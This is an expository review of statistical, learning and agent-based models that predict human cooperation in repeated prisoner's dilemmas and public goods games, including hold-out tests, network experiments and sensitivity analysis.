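A simulation can help people choose between rules only if it predicts behaviour under untried rules. A close fit to past experiments doesn't guarantee this, because the model may have fitted peculiarities of those experiments. Researchers can test for this with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which laboratories have run with many different payoffs and continuation probabilities (delta), by fitting a model to some of the games and predicting play in the rest.

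### One formula for the first round, another for later rounds

*Predicting Human Cooperation* (Nay and Vorobeychik, 2016) combines 168,386 choices from eight earlier papers. The data cover 30 game structures, each with its own payoffs and rules, and cooperation rates ranged from 10% to 78% across these structures.

The model consists of two logistic regressions, one for the first round and one for all later rounds. Each multiplies the features of the situation by weights, adds up the results, and converts the resulting score into a probability of cooperation with the logit formula. The weights are those that make the observed choices most probable, so the score doesn't represent what a choice is worth to the player.

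Both regressions use the payoff ratios r1 and r2, delta, and delta multiplied by each ratio. The products allow payoffs to matter more in longer games. The regressions also include whether the number of rounds is fixed or random, whether payoffs are random ("risk"), whether play is continuous, and the chance that the experimenter reverses a player's choice ("error"). For a game of fixed length, delta is the value that would give the same average length, so a ten-round game has a delta of 0.9.

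The regression for later rounds adds the round number and what each player did in the previous round. It also multiplies the other player's last choice by the error rate, because a defection means less if it may have been an accident. A final term lets delta have a different effect when the number of rounds is random.

### Holding out one game at a time

Nay and Vorobeychik tested the model by estimating its weights from 29 of the 30 game structures and predicting play in the one left out. They did this for each structure in turn.

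To predict individual choices, the researchers gave the model the real players' choices from the previous round. To predict cooperation rates, they gave it only the rules of the game and had simulated players make their own first choices and react to one another, so any early mistake carried over into later rounds.

The table compares the full model with four alternatives. The first uses only the first-round inputs in every round, and the second uses only the later-round regression. The third is experience-weighted attraction, a learning model. The fourth always predicts the average of the other games. The typical error is the root mean squared error, in percentage points.

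| | Full model | First-round inputs only | Later-round regression only | Learning model | Average of other games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, first round | 68% | 62% | 57% | 48% | 48% |
| Correct choices, later rounds | 86% | 68% | 85% | 62% | 62% |
| Correlation with average cooperation | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.11 | −0.72 |
| Typical error in average cooperation | 12.6 | 11.3 | 13.6 | 19.4 | 20.3 |
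| Correlation with cooperation round by round | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.24 | −0.70 |

The test itself produces the negative correlations in the last column. Removing a game with high cooperation lowers the average of the remaining games, so the games with the most cooperation get the lowest predictions.

The full model is clearly more accurate than this average, with a typical error almost 8 points smaller. But the version with only first-round inputs predicts average cooperation about as well as the full model, with no statistically significant difference between them. Modelling how people react to each other therefore adds little when predicting how much they will cooperate in a new game. It helps much more when predicting what a particular person will do next.

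### Why a player's last move predicts the next one

The most informative input for later rounds is the player's own previous choice. People often repeat that choice, which makes the 86% accuracy less impressive.

For comparison, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, analysed 232,298 choices from a partly overlapping set of experiments in which players saw each other's moves without error. People cooperated at the following rates after each possible outcome of the previous round.

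| Own last choice | Other's last choice | Number of choices | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 59,436 | 96.6% |
| Cooperate | Defect | 16,704 | 30.6% |
| Defect | Cooperate | 16,704 | 33.2% |
| Defect | Defect | 74,624 | 5.2% |

In these data, predicting that everyone repeats their last move would be right about 86% of the time after the first round, and predicting cooperation only when both players have just cooperated would be right about 90% of the time. The comparison with Nay and Vorobeychik is rough because their games differ and they averaged accuracy over game structures, but most of the 86% probably comes from players repeating their last move.

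The table also gives reason to doubt that a player's own last move matters more than the other player's. A defection by either player lowers cooperation from 97% to about a third. The two players made the same choice in 80% of the previous rounds, so a regression has limited information for separating their effects. Nay and Vorobeychik also included games with reversed choices, where the other player's move is a less reliable signal.

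The last move may predict the next one without causing it. If half of the players always cooperate and half never do, each player's last move predicts the next perfectly, but forcing a defector to cooperate once would not change any later moves.

### What the simulated games suggest about design

After the test, Nay and Vorobeychik fitted the model to all 30 structures and simulated thousands of new games to see which features most affected cooperation. Delta and r2 had very large positive effects. A random number of rounds and a higher r1 had moderately large positive effects, while error and risk reduced cooperation.

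They also fixed the chance of cooperation in the first round and let the model produce the later rounds.

| Game settings | First-round cooperation set to | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 30 structures | 0% | 18% |
| Average of the 30 structures | 100% | 68% |
| Most favourable to cooperation | 0% | 43% |
| Least favourable to cooperation | 100% | 35% |

A bad start in a favourable game therefore leads to slightly more cooperation than a good start in an unfavourable one. With average settings, cooperation is 50 percentage points higher after a good start than after a bad one.

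The gap is even larger in real games. In the data of Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, players cooperated in 91% of later rounds if both had cooperated in the first round, and in 7% if both had defected. But those players chose their first moves, so an institution that made everyone cooperate in the first round would produce a similar gap only if people who were forced to cooperate later behaved like those who chose to.

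### How far the design advice goes beyond the data

Many of the simulated games are unlike any game in the data. The simulation drew error rates between 0 and 0.5, but the highest rate in the experiments was 0.125, so three quarters of the simulated range lies outside the observed range. At an error rate of 0.5, each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, whatever they intended.

Some of the simulated payoffs also fall outside the range used in the experiments. Nay and Vorobeychik define a repeated prisoner's dilemma as one in which R is greater than (S + T)/2, so that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other. This requires r2 to be above 0.5. In the experiments r2 ranged from 0.53 to 0.95, but the simulation drew it from 0 to 1, with r1 always below r2. If the draws were spread evenly over the permitted values, only about one simulated game in twelve fell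 within the observed ranges of all four parameters (r1, r2, delta and error).

Even within those ranges, the evidence for some effects is limited. All five structures with errors come from one paper. In three of its games with the same payoffs and delta, cooperation was 74% with no errors, 78% with an error rate of 0.0625 and 57% with a rate of 0.125. A small chance of error may therefore not reduce cooperation, although the model assumes that the score changes steadily as the error rate rises.

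Only two structures have random payoffs, so when Nay and Vorobeychik held out one of them, they had to estimate the effect of risk from the other. In one of the original experiments, random payoffs lowered cooperation from 57% to 31%, but the model predicted almost no difference.

Predicting one held-out structure is also easier than predicting a new experiment. Of the 30 structures, 28 come from a paper that supplied at least one other structure, often with the same payoffs or the same delta. The training data therefore usually include people from the same laboratory who followed similar instructions. Nay and Vorobeychik also held out larger random groups of structures, and the full model still predicted better than the learning model and the simple average until they split the games into just two groups. But random groups can still leave games from the same paper in the training data, so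 leaving out every game from one paper at a time would be a stricter test.

The finding that r2 matters more than r1 needs similar caution. The two ratios have a correlation of about 0.78 across the 30 structures, so their effects are hard to separate with these data. Nay and Vorobeychik advise designers to increase the advantage of mutual cooperation over being the only cooperator, R − S. Designers could do that by making lone cooperators worse off. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, lowering S to −5 raises r2 from 0.6 to 0.8, but it also lowers r1 and makes cooperating riskier. A model that gives more weight to r2 could then predict more cooperation. Raising R or lowering T avoids this problem because it increases both ratios.

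### Learning from payoffs after every round

The learning model in the comparison, experience-weighted attraction, comes from the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho. Every action has a running score, its attraction, which changes after each round:

new attraction = (memory × old experience × old attraction + weight × payoff)/new experience

new experience = memory × (1 − kappa) × old experience + 1

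Memory, between 0 and 1, determines how much the past counts. The payoff from the action the player took has a weight of 1, and the payoff any other action would have earned has a weight of w. If w is 0, players learn only from the payoffs they received, which is reinforcement learning. If w is 1, they learn equally from the payoffs they missed, which gives the same result as forming beliefs about others and responding to those beliefs. Attractions behave like averages of past payoffs when kappa is 0 and like running totals when it is 1. The logit rule then turns the attractions into probabilities.

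Suppose two players have just cooperated in the game with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each received 3 and would have received 5 by defecting. Suppose also that both attractions started at 2, memory is 0.8, old experience is 1, kappa is 0 and choice sensitivity (lambda) is 1. The result then depends on w as follows.

| w | Attraction of cooperating | Attraction of defecting | Cooperation probability in the next round |
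|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 3.67 | 0.25 |

When both players cooperate, a player who gives full weight to missed payoffs learns that defecting would have earned a higher payoff. The formula leaves out the later rounds of cooperation that defecting could prevent.

This helps explain why the learning model did so badly in the hold-out test. Nay and Vorobeychik used a version that calculates memory and w from a player's experience instead of estimating them. It uses the payoffs but leaves out delta, error and the other rules, and in the first round the player has no experience for it to use. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against learning in general.

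### Finding types of learners in public goods games

Janssen and Ahn (2005), in *Learning, signaling and social preferences in a public good game*, extended the same learning model by adding concern for others to the payoff in its update formula. They followed Charness and Rabin's model, but compared the player with the others' average instead of a single partner. They used older public goods experiments with groups of 4 to 40 players and games of 10 to 60 rounds.

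They also added a bonus for signalling, because a player may give a lot early on to encourage others to follow:

bonus = MPCR × contribution × theta × (share of rounds left)^eta

Theta measures how much influence the player expects to have, and eta measures how quickly this motive fades. The bonus is zero in the last round, which may be another reason contributions decline.

When Janssen and Ahn assumed all players were alike, the version of the model with social preferences, learning and signalling fitted best, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The estimated w was between 0.55 and 0.72, which means that players gave considerable weight to the payoffs they would have received from choices they did not make. Signalling was strong but brief in the 10-round games, and weaker but longer-lasting in the 40- and 60-round games.

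They then added types of player to the model until another type no longer improved the fit enough to justify including it. This gave eight types in the 10-round games but only two in the longer ones. When they estimated the model separately for each player, most players were closer to belief learning than to reinforcement learning, most disliked inequality, and fewer than 10% simply maximised their own payoff.

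The number of types depends on the method and the data. Hausladen and colleagues found six groups in 10-round games by comparing how people's contributions changed over the rounds. Janssen and Ahn chose their models by how well the models fitted the data used to estimate them, with a penalty for complexity, so we don't know how well their types would predict a new game. In the journal version, Janssen and Ahn (2006) concluded that researchers still lacked a powerful way to choose between such models.

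### Learning only how to begin

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder propose a much simpler kind of learning. Their data come from 17 papers and cover 161 laboratory sessions, 2,612 participants, and 28 combinations of payoffs and delta. In each session, participants played a series of repeated games, each with a randomly chosen partner and a random number of rounds. The rules stayed the same, so participants could learn from one game to the next.

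The model assumes that people learn only whether to cooperate in the first round of a game. In later rounds, they all react to the previous round in the same way, regardless of the payoffs or how much experience they have.

First-round cooperation depends on the game's risk-dominance margin, the amount by which delta exceeds the risk-dominance threshold of 1 − r1. With r1 = 0.4 and delta = 0.75, for example, the margin is 0.15. It also depends on the player's experience:

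first-round probability = 1/(1 + exp(−(−0.268 + 1.291 × margin + experience)))

Experience starts at zero. After each repeated game, the model adds 0.182 times the player's total payoff in that game to experience if the player began by cooperating, and subtracts that amount if the player began by defecting. Payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation gives 1 per round and mutual defection gives 0.

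Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder give an example with a margin of zero, in which a new player cooperates with probability 43%. If the first game lasts five rounds and both players cooperate throughout, the player earns 5, and the probability rises to about 66%. If the player defects against a cooperator in the first round and both defect afterwards, the player earns 3, and the probability falls to about 31%. By the same formula, the exploited partner loses 2 and cooperates with probability 35% in the next game.

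In the fitted model, players in later rounds cooperate with probability 99.5% after both cooperated, 1.2% after both defected, and 35.5% after one cooperated and the other defected. These figures are more extreme than the observed ones because the model was estimated to match cooperation rates over time instead of individual choices.

With these probabilities, a pair that starts with different choices has a 13% chance of reaching mutual cooperation in the next round and a 42% chance of reaching mutual defection. Otherwise, they make different choices again. If the game lasts long enough, the pair is about three times as likely to reach mutual defection first as mutual cooperation. Both outcomes tend to last once reached, which is why the first round matters so much.

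The real games support this. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder report in their appendix that the outcome of the first round explains 58% of the variation in how much people cooperate in the rest of a game. Payoffs and delta alone explain 19%, and combining them with the first-round outcome explains 59%, so the rules seem to affect later cooperation mainly by changing how people play the first round.

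Case-based decision theory, another way to model learning from past games, assumes that people judge an action by how well it turned out in similar situations they remember. Guilfoos and Pape (2016), in *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory*, found that the theory fitted changes in cooperation over time better than an existing regression model did. Their estimates suggest that people aim for a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tried letting such a target vary in their own model, but this didn't improve its predictions.

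### Three tests of the learning model

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder compared their learning model with a linear function of the margin and with several machine-learning methods that could use the payoffs, delta, and the number and length of the games. To predict a session, the learning model used only the rules and the number and length of the games, and simulated all the choices and payoffs.

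They first held out a tenth of the sessions at a time. Other sessions with the same payoffs and delta could remain in the training data, which makes this test easier in one respect than Nay and Vorobeychik's. They then held out entire ranges of the margin, so each method had to predict games unlike those it had learned from. Finally, they used the first halves of some sessions to predict the second halves of others. The table gives typical errors in average cooperation, in percentage points, calculated from their mean squared errors.

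| What the model had to predict | Same rate for every session | Line based on the margin | Best machine-learning method | Learning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sessions | 22.7 | 13.7 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| New ranges of the margin | 29.7 | 16.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Second halves of other sessions | 26.4 | 16.8 | 15.9 | 14.8 |

The six-parameter learning model predicts new sessions about as well as the best machine-learning method, with a difference of 0.3 points that is not statistically significant. Its advantage is larger in the two harder tests, where the games are less familiar, but in both it narrowly misses statistical significance against the best machine-learning method.

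Part of the learning model's success comes from using the actual lengths of the games. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder reported in a 2022 lecture that the learning model and the machine-learning method had the same typical error, about 12.6 points, without this information. An experimenter can draw the random lengths in advance, but someone designing an institution usually can't know how long each relationship will last.

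The learning model may have little room for improvement. Among sessions with the same payoffs and delta, cooperation in the second half varied with a standard deviation of about 14 points. A forecast based only on the payoffs and delta could not predict that variation, and the learning model's error for second halves was only slightly larger than 14 points.

### Different behaviour from identical players

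All simulated players follow the same learning rule, but they soon behave differently because they meet different partners and play games of different lengths. Adding a second type of player, with its own parameters, reduced the typical error for new sessions by only about 0.1 points.

Inferring players' types from their play can be misleading. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder applied a standard method for estimating strategies to both real and simulated data. In a treatment with a margin of 0.11, the method classified 41% of the real players as always defecting, but also 30% of the simulated players, who were all identical at the start. Some apparently committed defectors may have just had bad luck in their first few games.

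Types are more useful for predicting an individual's next move. Assuming that people repeat their last move correctly predicted 84.6% of all choices. The learning model correctly predicted 87.6% with one type and 88.3% with three. A machine-learning method that used the same one-round memory reached 90.8%, so the learning model misses some regularities in individual behaviour that largely cancel out in the average.

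### What happens in longer sessions

The rules have only a small effect on people who are new to the game. In the fitted model, raising the margin from 0 to 0.3 increases first-round cooperation in the first game from 43% to 53%. The effect grows with experience. In the real sessions, first-round cooperation rose over time when the margin was above 0.15, fell when it was negative and stayed around 50% in between. By the last game of a session, learning accounts for about 88% of the differences between treatments in the model's predicted first-round cooperation. A short trial of a new rule could therefore seriously underestimate its eventual effect.

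Some of the best evidence that experience matters comes from random variation in how long games last. Several studies cited by Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder found that people were more likely to cooperate at the start of a game if the previous one had lasted longer than expected. Because the length was random, differences between cooperative and selfish people are unlikely to explain this. The model predicts the same effect, because the gains from mutual cooperation accumulate over a longer game, while the gain from defecting in the first round comes immediately.

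They simulated 10,000 repeated games for six treatments to see what cooperation rates learning might lead to. The table shows the median rate, with the range containing the middle 90% of simulated groups in parentheses.

| Margin | Delta | Groups of 14 | Groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.32 | 0.50 | 1% (0–4) | 1% (0–2) |
| −0.11 | 0.50 | 1% (0–5) | 1% (0–2) |
| 0.11 | 0.50 | 40% (0–79) | 43% (15–64) |
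| −0.07 | 0.75 | 6% (0–38) | 5% (0–28) |
| 0.14 | 0.75 | 51% (18–83) | 52% (35–68) |
| 0.36 | 0.75 | 80% (54–100) | 79% (68–88) |

When the margin is slightly positive, identical groups under identical rules can end up with very different rates of cooperation. With a margin of 0.11, even groups of 1,000 ranged from 24% to 60%. The range shrank to between 44% and 49% when every game had exactly its expected length, so much of the variation in large groups comes from the random lengths of the games. Researchers who compare two rules with only one or two sessions each could easily mistake luck for an effect of the rules.

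The forecasts for 10,000 games go far beyond the evidence, because the median real session had 21 games. They also depend on how long people remember. In the main model, a payoff from the first game counts as much as one from the latest, so early luck can have lasting effects. A version in which old experience fades predicted the real sessions slightly worse, but the difference was not significant. We therefore can't tell from these data which version is right, and the two could give quite different long-run forecasts.

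The learning model's predictions about how payoffs affect cooperation also differ from Nay and Vorobeychik's. If r1 stays fixed, a higher r2 means less greed and more fear. Their simulations suggest that this generally increases cooperation by a large amount. In the learning model, it increases cooperation when the margin is high but reduces it when the margin is low. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder note that too few experiments have varied the payoffs in this way to test the prediction.

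Both models may also struggle when a new rule changes what people can see. In a modelling competition described in *Predicting Behavior in New Behavioral Experiments*, entrants used data from one resource-harvesting experiment to predict the results of another in which participants had limited vision. The simplest model did best, but every model underestimated how much people would harvest. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder left out games in which players see each other's moves imperfectly or make moves they did not intend. People seem to remember more than one round in such games, perhaps because a single defection may be an accident. There are too few experiments on these games to fit and test a comparable model.

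## From individual choice rules to group outcomes in a simulation

A choice rule gives the probability that one person cooperates, but the outcome for a group also depends on how its members respond to one another. A simulation calculates these responses round by round.

### One simulated round

The computer first creates the agents. If researchers have estimated the rule separately for each participant in an experiment, the computer can give each agent the parameters of a randomly chosen participant. It then assigns the agents to groups, or to positions in a network where each agent interacts only with its neighbours. The agents' first choices can come from the first round of an experiment.

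In each later round, the computer calculates every agent's probability of contributing and draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each agent. An agent contributes if the number is below that probability. The computer then works out the payoffs and updates whatever the rule depends on, such as expectations or experience.

Consider a rule in which people respond to the share of others who contributed in the previous round:

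contribution probability = 1/(1 + exp(−10 × (share − theta)))

Here theta is the share at which a person is equally likely to contribute or not. The table shows one round of the all-or-nothing game with four players, 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. Agents A, B and C contributed in the previous round, and D is a free rider.

| Agent | Theta | Others who contributed last round | Probability | Random number | Contribution | Payoff | Probability in the next round |
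|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 2 of 3 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 20 | 16 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 20 | 16 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0 | 36 | 0.66 |
| D | – | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

C had a 0.66 probability of contributing but drew a higher number and did not contribute, so B's probability falls from 0.84 to 0.16. If C had contributed, B's probability would have stayed at 0.84. The same four agents can therefore keep cooperating in one run and stop within a few rounds in another, so we can learn little about the rule from a single run.

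*How Many Times Should One Run a Computational Simulation?* recommends choosing the number of runs by statistical power analysis. A modeller needs about 64 runs of each of two institutions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation takes almost 1,600 runs of each. With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more than its p-value. Extra runs reduce the effect of chance within the simulation, but they do not correct a wrong rule or a badly estimated parameter.

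The mean over all runs can hide a split between groups where cooperation collapsed and groups that cooperated fully. Modellers should therefore also report how widely the runs vary, how often groups reach a target, how individual contributions are spread, and what the players earn.

### How a small difference can decide the outcome

Now suppose that everyone in a very large group has the same theta and sees what share of the whole group contributed. Chance then hardly matters, because the share who contribute is almost exactly equal to each person's probability p. The next round follows from the last:

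p(next) = 1/(1 + exp(−10 × (p − theta)))

The table shows the percentage who contribute.

| Theta | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 65 | 62 | 56 | 39 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 73 | 79 | 87 | 94 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 82 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

With a theta of 0.6, cooperation collapses if 65% of people contribute at the start but climbs if 70% do. The tipping point is just over 67%. It is higher than theta because, when 60% contribute, each person's probability of contributing in the next round is only 50%.

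Lowering theta to 0.5 moves the tipping point to 50%, so cooperation no longer collapses in the group that started at 65%. An institution that made people slightly more willing to contribute could have this effect. The same change would make almost no difference to a group that started at 40%, where cooperation collapses either way, or at 80%, where it rises either way.

Near a tipping point, small errors in the parameters can reverse a prediction. If the true theta is 0.58 and the researchers estimate 0.60, they will predict that cooperation collapses in the group starting at 65%, when it actually climbs to 98%. In small groups, chance can also reverse a prediction. If 24 people each contribute with probability 65%, there is a 36% chance that at least 17 contribute, which puts the group above the tipping point for a theta of 0.6. In a group of 2,400, the chance of starting above it is about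 1%.

Tipping requires that a one-point rise in cooperation can raise the next round's cooperation by more than one point, which in this formula is possible only if the choice sensitivity is above 4. Weber and colleagues found that the average American or British student gave only 0.44 tokens more for each extra token from others. If everyone responded like that, contributions would settle at the same level wherever they started. The low and high clusters in the Honduran villages could come from stronger responses to one another or from lasting differences between the groups.

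A group may have no tipping point if people's thresholds differ, even when each person responds steeply to the number of contributors. Battu and Srinivasan (2020), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation in public good games*, simulated 100 agents who followed the same kind of formula, but with a response so steep that they almost always contributed once the number of contributors passed their threshold. The thresholds were initially spread evenly from 1 to 100. If 40 agents contributed in one round, about 40 had thresholds low enough to contribute in the next, so cooperation stayed close to whatever level it started at.

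After every ten rounds, each of these agents might copy the threshold of a randomly chosen agent, depending on that agent's payoff and prestige. Contributing raised prestige and free riding lowered it. Over 5,000 generations, cooperation became high when prestige mattered at least as much as payoffs and sensitivity to payoffs was low. When prestige mattered far more than payoffs, at least half of the agents ended with a threshold of zero. These results show that imitation could lead to high cooperation, but Battu and Srinivasan did not estimate the sensitivities to payoffs and prestige from people's choices.

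Conditional cooperation can also make group size more important. *Evolution of Conditional Cooperation* (Janssen, 2022) describes a simulation in which larger groups cooperated significantly less, unlike in an earlier model whose agents followed fixed strategies. A defection does more damage among conditional cooperators because it both reduces the public good and lowers the others' expectations.

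### Fitting rules to people in a network

Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, tested whether cooperation spreads from person to person. Online workers played ten rounds in networks of 24 people. Each person had five neighbours and received 10 points per round. Each contributed point returned 0.4 points to the contributor and 0.4 to each neighbour.

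The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six, in which all of a player's neighbours were also each other's neighbours, to a random network in which few were. In 23 games, contributions did not differ significantly between the networks in any round, although many theorists had expected conditional cooperators to do better in tightly knit groups, where they could reinforce one another. Some networks had only three or four games, so a small difference could have gone undetected.

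Suri and Watts then let a computer play four of the 24 positions without telling participants. In 13 games the artificial players always gave 10 points, and in 17 games they always gave nothing. Almost every participant had exactly one of them as a neighbour. People gave more next to a full contributor and less next to a free rider, but the effect was not consistently larger in tightly knit networks. The neighbours of an artificial player behaved more alike if they were connected to each other, but this helped free riding spread as much as contributing.

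In another 20 games, Suri and Watts put the full contributors in adjacent pairs. People next to two full contributors gave more than people next to none but less than people next to one, perhaps because having two generous neighbours made free riding tempting. People two steps away gave slightly less than players in the same positions had given in the games without artificial players. The full contributors thus increased giving among their direct neighbours but not beyond them. Spreading the full contributors out worked better. For each extra point these contributors gave, the 20 participants gave 0.80 to 1.38 extra points, depending on the network.

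Wunder, Suri and Watts (2013), in *Empirical Agent Based Models of Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, used these games to build a simulation. They tried several rules that predict a player's contribution from what the player and the neighbours gave in the previous round. The simplest rule with both inputs is

predicted contribution = b1 × own last contribution + b2 × neighbours' last average

A "discounted" version gives the neighbours more weight early in the game, when there is still time to benefit from encouraging them. With a discount factor of 0.5, for example, the neighbours' weight in the second round is almost twice their weight in the last. Other versions use a threshold or let contributions fall when neighbours give a lot, as triangle contributors' do.

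Wunder and colleagues held out one game at a time and predicted each contribution in it. The typical error was 2.25 points out of 10 when the rule used only the player's own last contribution, 3.16 when it used only the neighbours' average, and 2.18 when it used both. The most complicated rule reduced the error only to 2.14. Estimating the two-input rule separately for each player reduced it more, to 1.83, even though each estimate used much less data.

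The individually fitted rules also reproduced the average contribution in each round so well that the simulated and real curves are hard to tell apart by eye. But the agents' individual contributions differed from people's. About 70% of real first-round contributions were either 0 or 10, and these two peaks remained throughout the game as people moved from 10 to 0. The simulated agents reduced their contributions gradually, so many gave middle amounts that few people chose.

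Suppose a player gave 10 points, the neighbours gave an average of 5, b1 is 0.6 and b2 is 0.3. The rule predicts that the player will give 7.5 points. If three quarters of such players give 10 again and the rest give nothing, their average is also 7.5, but no player gives close to 7.5.

### Repeating, stopping or picking at random

Wunder and colleagues turned each prediction into probabilities to produce the two peaks. A player who contributed in the last round now gives the same amount again, gives nothing, or gives a random amount from 1 to 10. A player who gave nothing usually does so again, but occasionally gives a random amount.

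The probability of giving the same amount again is roughly the predicted contribution divided by the last one, or 7.5/10 = 75% in the example. If the player picks a random amount 5% of the time, this probability needs a small correction to keep the average at 7.5. The player then repeats the 10 points with probability 72%, gives nothing with probability 23% and picks at random with probability 5%.

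To test these rules, Wunder and colleagues fitted them to half of the games, simulated new games, and compared the distribution of simulated contributions with that in the other half. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. The table gives averages over the four kinds of game.

| Rule | Divergence when agents give the predicted amount | Divergence when agents repeat, stop or pick at random |
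|---|---|---|
| Own and neighbours' contributions | 2.42 | 0.59 |
| The same, discounted | 1.83 | 0.48 |
| Threshold | 1.52 | 0.50 |
| Discounted threshold | 3.17 | 0.66 |
| Fixed probabilities, ignoring neighbours | – | 0.59 |

For the discounted rule with both inputs, the divergence fell from 1.83 to 0.48. Most of this improvement comes from the three options, since a rule that used them with fixed probabilities and ignored the neighbours reached a divergence of 0.59. Experience-weighted attraction, the learning model that also did badly in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, reached only 1.12.

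A harder test took rules fitted only to games without artificial players and applied them to four new settings. The discounted rule had the lowest divergence in three of them, including games played months later by mostly different people who could also see what their neighbours' neighbours gave. It did less well when some neighbours were artificial free riders.

The three options also limit how these agents can respond. Generous neighbours make an agent more likely to repeat its last contribution, but it can move from 3 points to 6 only by a random pick. The rule suits games in which contributions mostly decline, but it may underestimate the effect of an institution that gets people to raise their contributions step by step.

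### Networks too large for the laboratory

Wunder and colleagues then used the discounted rule to simulate networks of up to 2,400 players, 100 times as many as in the experiments. People in a network of 24 are never more than a few steps apart, which might have hidden an effect of the network's shape. But contributions in the simulations did not depend on the network's size, which supports the finding that its shape matters little.

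Next, they varied the number of neighbours in networks of 240 players. The number did not affect contributions as long as it was the same for everyone, but contributions fell when some players had many more neighbours than others. Wunder and colleagues explain this by the way the game divides contributions. Players with many neighbours spread their contributions thinly, so players with few neighbours receive less than they give and cut back.

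This loss in contributions was smaller when well-connected players were mostly neighbours of each other, or when the most generous players had the most neighbours. Putting generous players in poorly connected positions reduced contributions further. The positions of generous players mattered much less when well-connected players were already neighbours of each other.

These results are hypotheses for new experiments, as Wunder and colleagues say. Their agents respond to contributions but not to payoffs, so they don't react to the fall in the MPCR that occurs when the number of neighbours grows and the multiplier stays the same. People's contributions decline faster when the MPCR is low, so the finding that the number of neighbours makes no difference is probably the least reliable.

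### Mixing different types of player

Experimenters can't easily recruit a group with exactly one free rider and three triangle contributors, but a simulation can include every possible combination. Researchers simulated all 495 possible groups of four drawn from nine types of player, including free riders, conditional cooperators, triangle contributors and people who always give everything. They ran a ten-round simulation of each group 100 times.

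Each agent's contribution combined what its type would give with what it believed others would give:

contribution = a × type's preferred contribution + b × expected contribution of others

One version used Fischbacher and Gächter's estimates of 0.242 for a and 0.666 for b. In others, the researchers shifted the weight step by step from types to beliefs.

They measured mixture by the chance that two randomly chosen members are of different types, and compared groups after adjusting for the number of members of each type. When the simulation included only free riders, conditional cooperators and triangle contributors, more mixed groups contributed less at almost every combination of weights on types and beliefs. When types and beliefs had equal weight, a group with two members of each of two types contributed about 1.1 tokens less, out of 20, than the separate effects of its members would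 predict. When only types mattered, the gap was about 2 tokens. When only beliefs mattered, mixture had no significant effect, because agents of every type followed the same rule.

A simple case shows where such a gap comes from. Four conditional cooperators who start at 10 tokens and then match the others' average from the previous round will keep giving 10, while four free riders give nothing. A group with two of each averages only 0.75 tokens over ten rounds, compared with a midpoint of 5. Each conditional cooperator sees that one other member gave the same amount and two gave nothing, so they cut their contribution by two thirds every round.

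With all nine types, mixing types lowered contributions significantly only when the weights were near the original estimates. Several of the added types ignore what others do, so a free rider cannot lower their contributions. Those simulations also gave rare types the same importance as common ones, which makes them less like real populations. In either case, the measured effect of mixing may simply arise because one free rider among conditional cooperators reduces contributions more than an average of the types would suggest.

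Another set of simulations began with an experiment in Cairo, where 72 students played ten rounds with 10 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.5. Agents based on these students gave an average of 2.25 tokens, compared with 2.27 in the experiment. The researchers had built the agents from the same ten rounds, so the match is not an out-of-sample test.

They then simulated 100 agents for 100 rounds and varied the share of each type. In otherwise random mixtures, average contributions fell below one token only if more than 40% of the agents were free riders. But when all the other agents were exact matchers, 10% free riders was enough. The share of free riders at which cooperation breaks down therefore depends on the types of the other agents.

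The difference comes largely from people who give more than others do. Contributions stayed above one token even when these people made up just 5% of a random mixture. When others give 2 tokens or less, the simulated agents of this type give an average of 1.9 tokens more than others gave. They do this for all 100 rounds, although the researchers observed the students for only ten. Andreozzi and colleagues found that many people become less willing to match others within ten rounds, so the simulated contributions may stay too high in the long run.

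### Finding out which inputs matter

Sensitivity analysis shows how much a simulation's results depend on its inputs. According to *Sensitivity analysis* (2016), modellers usually want to know whether a result is robust, which inputs affect it most, how the inputs interact, and in which direction each one moves the outcome.

The simplest method changes one input at a time, but it can miss large effects that appear only when inputs change together. In the tipping example, a baseline with a theta of 0.5 and a starting cooperation rate of 70% produces a final rate of 99%. Raising theta to 0.6 lowers the final rate to 98%, and lowering the starting rate to 65% leaves it at 99%. Making both changes at once reduces it to almost zero.

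Global sensitivity analysis avoids this by varying all the inputs together over their full ranges. The computing time needed to test every combination grows quickly. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) tested five values for each of six parameters in a model of reciprocity, which required 15,625 combinations. Testing ten values for each would have required a million.

Latin hypercube sampling needs far fewer settings. To choose 100 settings, the computer divides the range of each input into 100 equal slices and uses every slice exactly once, combining slices from different inputs at random. The 100 settings then cover the whole range of every input, however many inputs there are. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (2019) explains the method for beginners.

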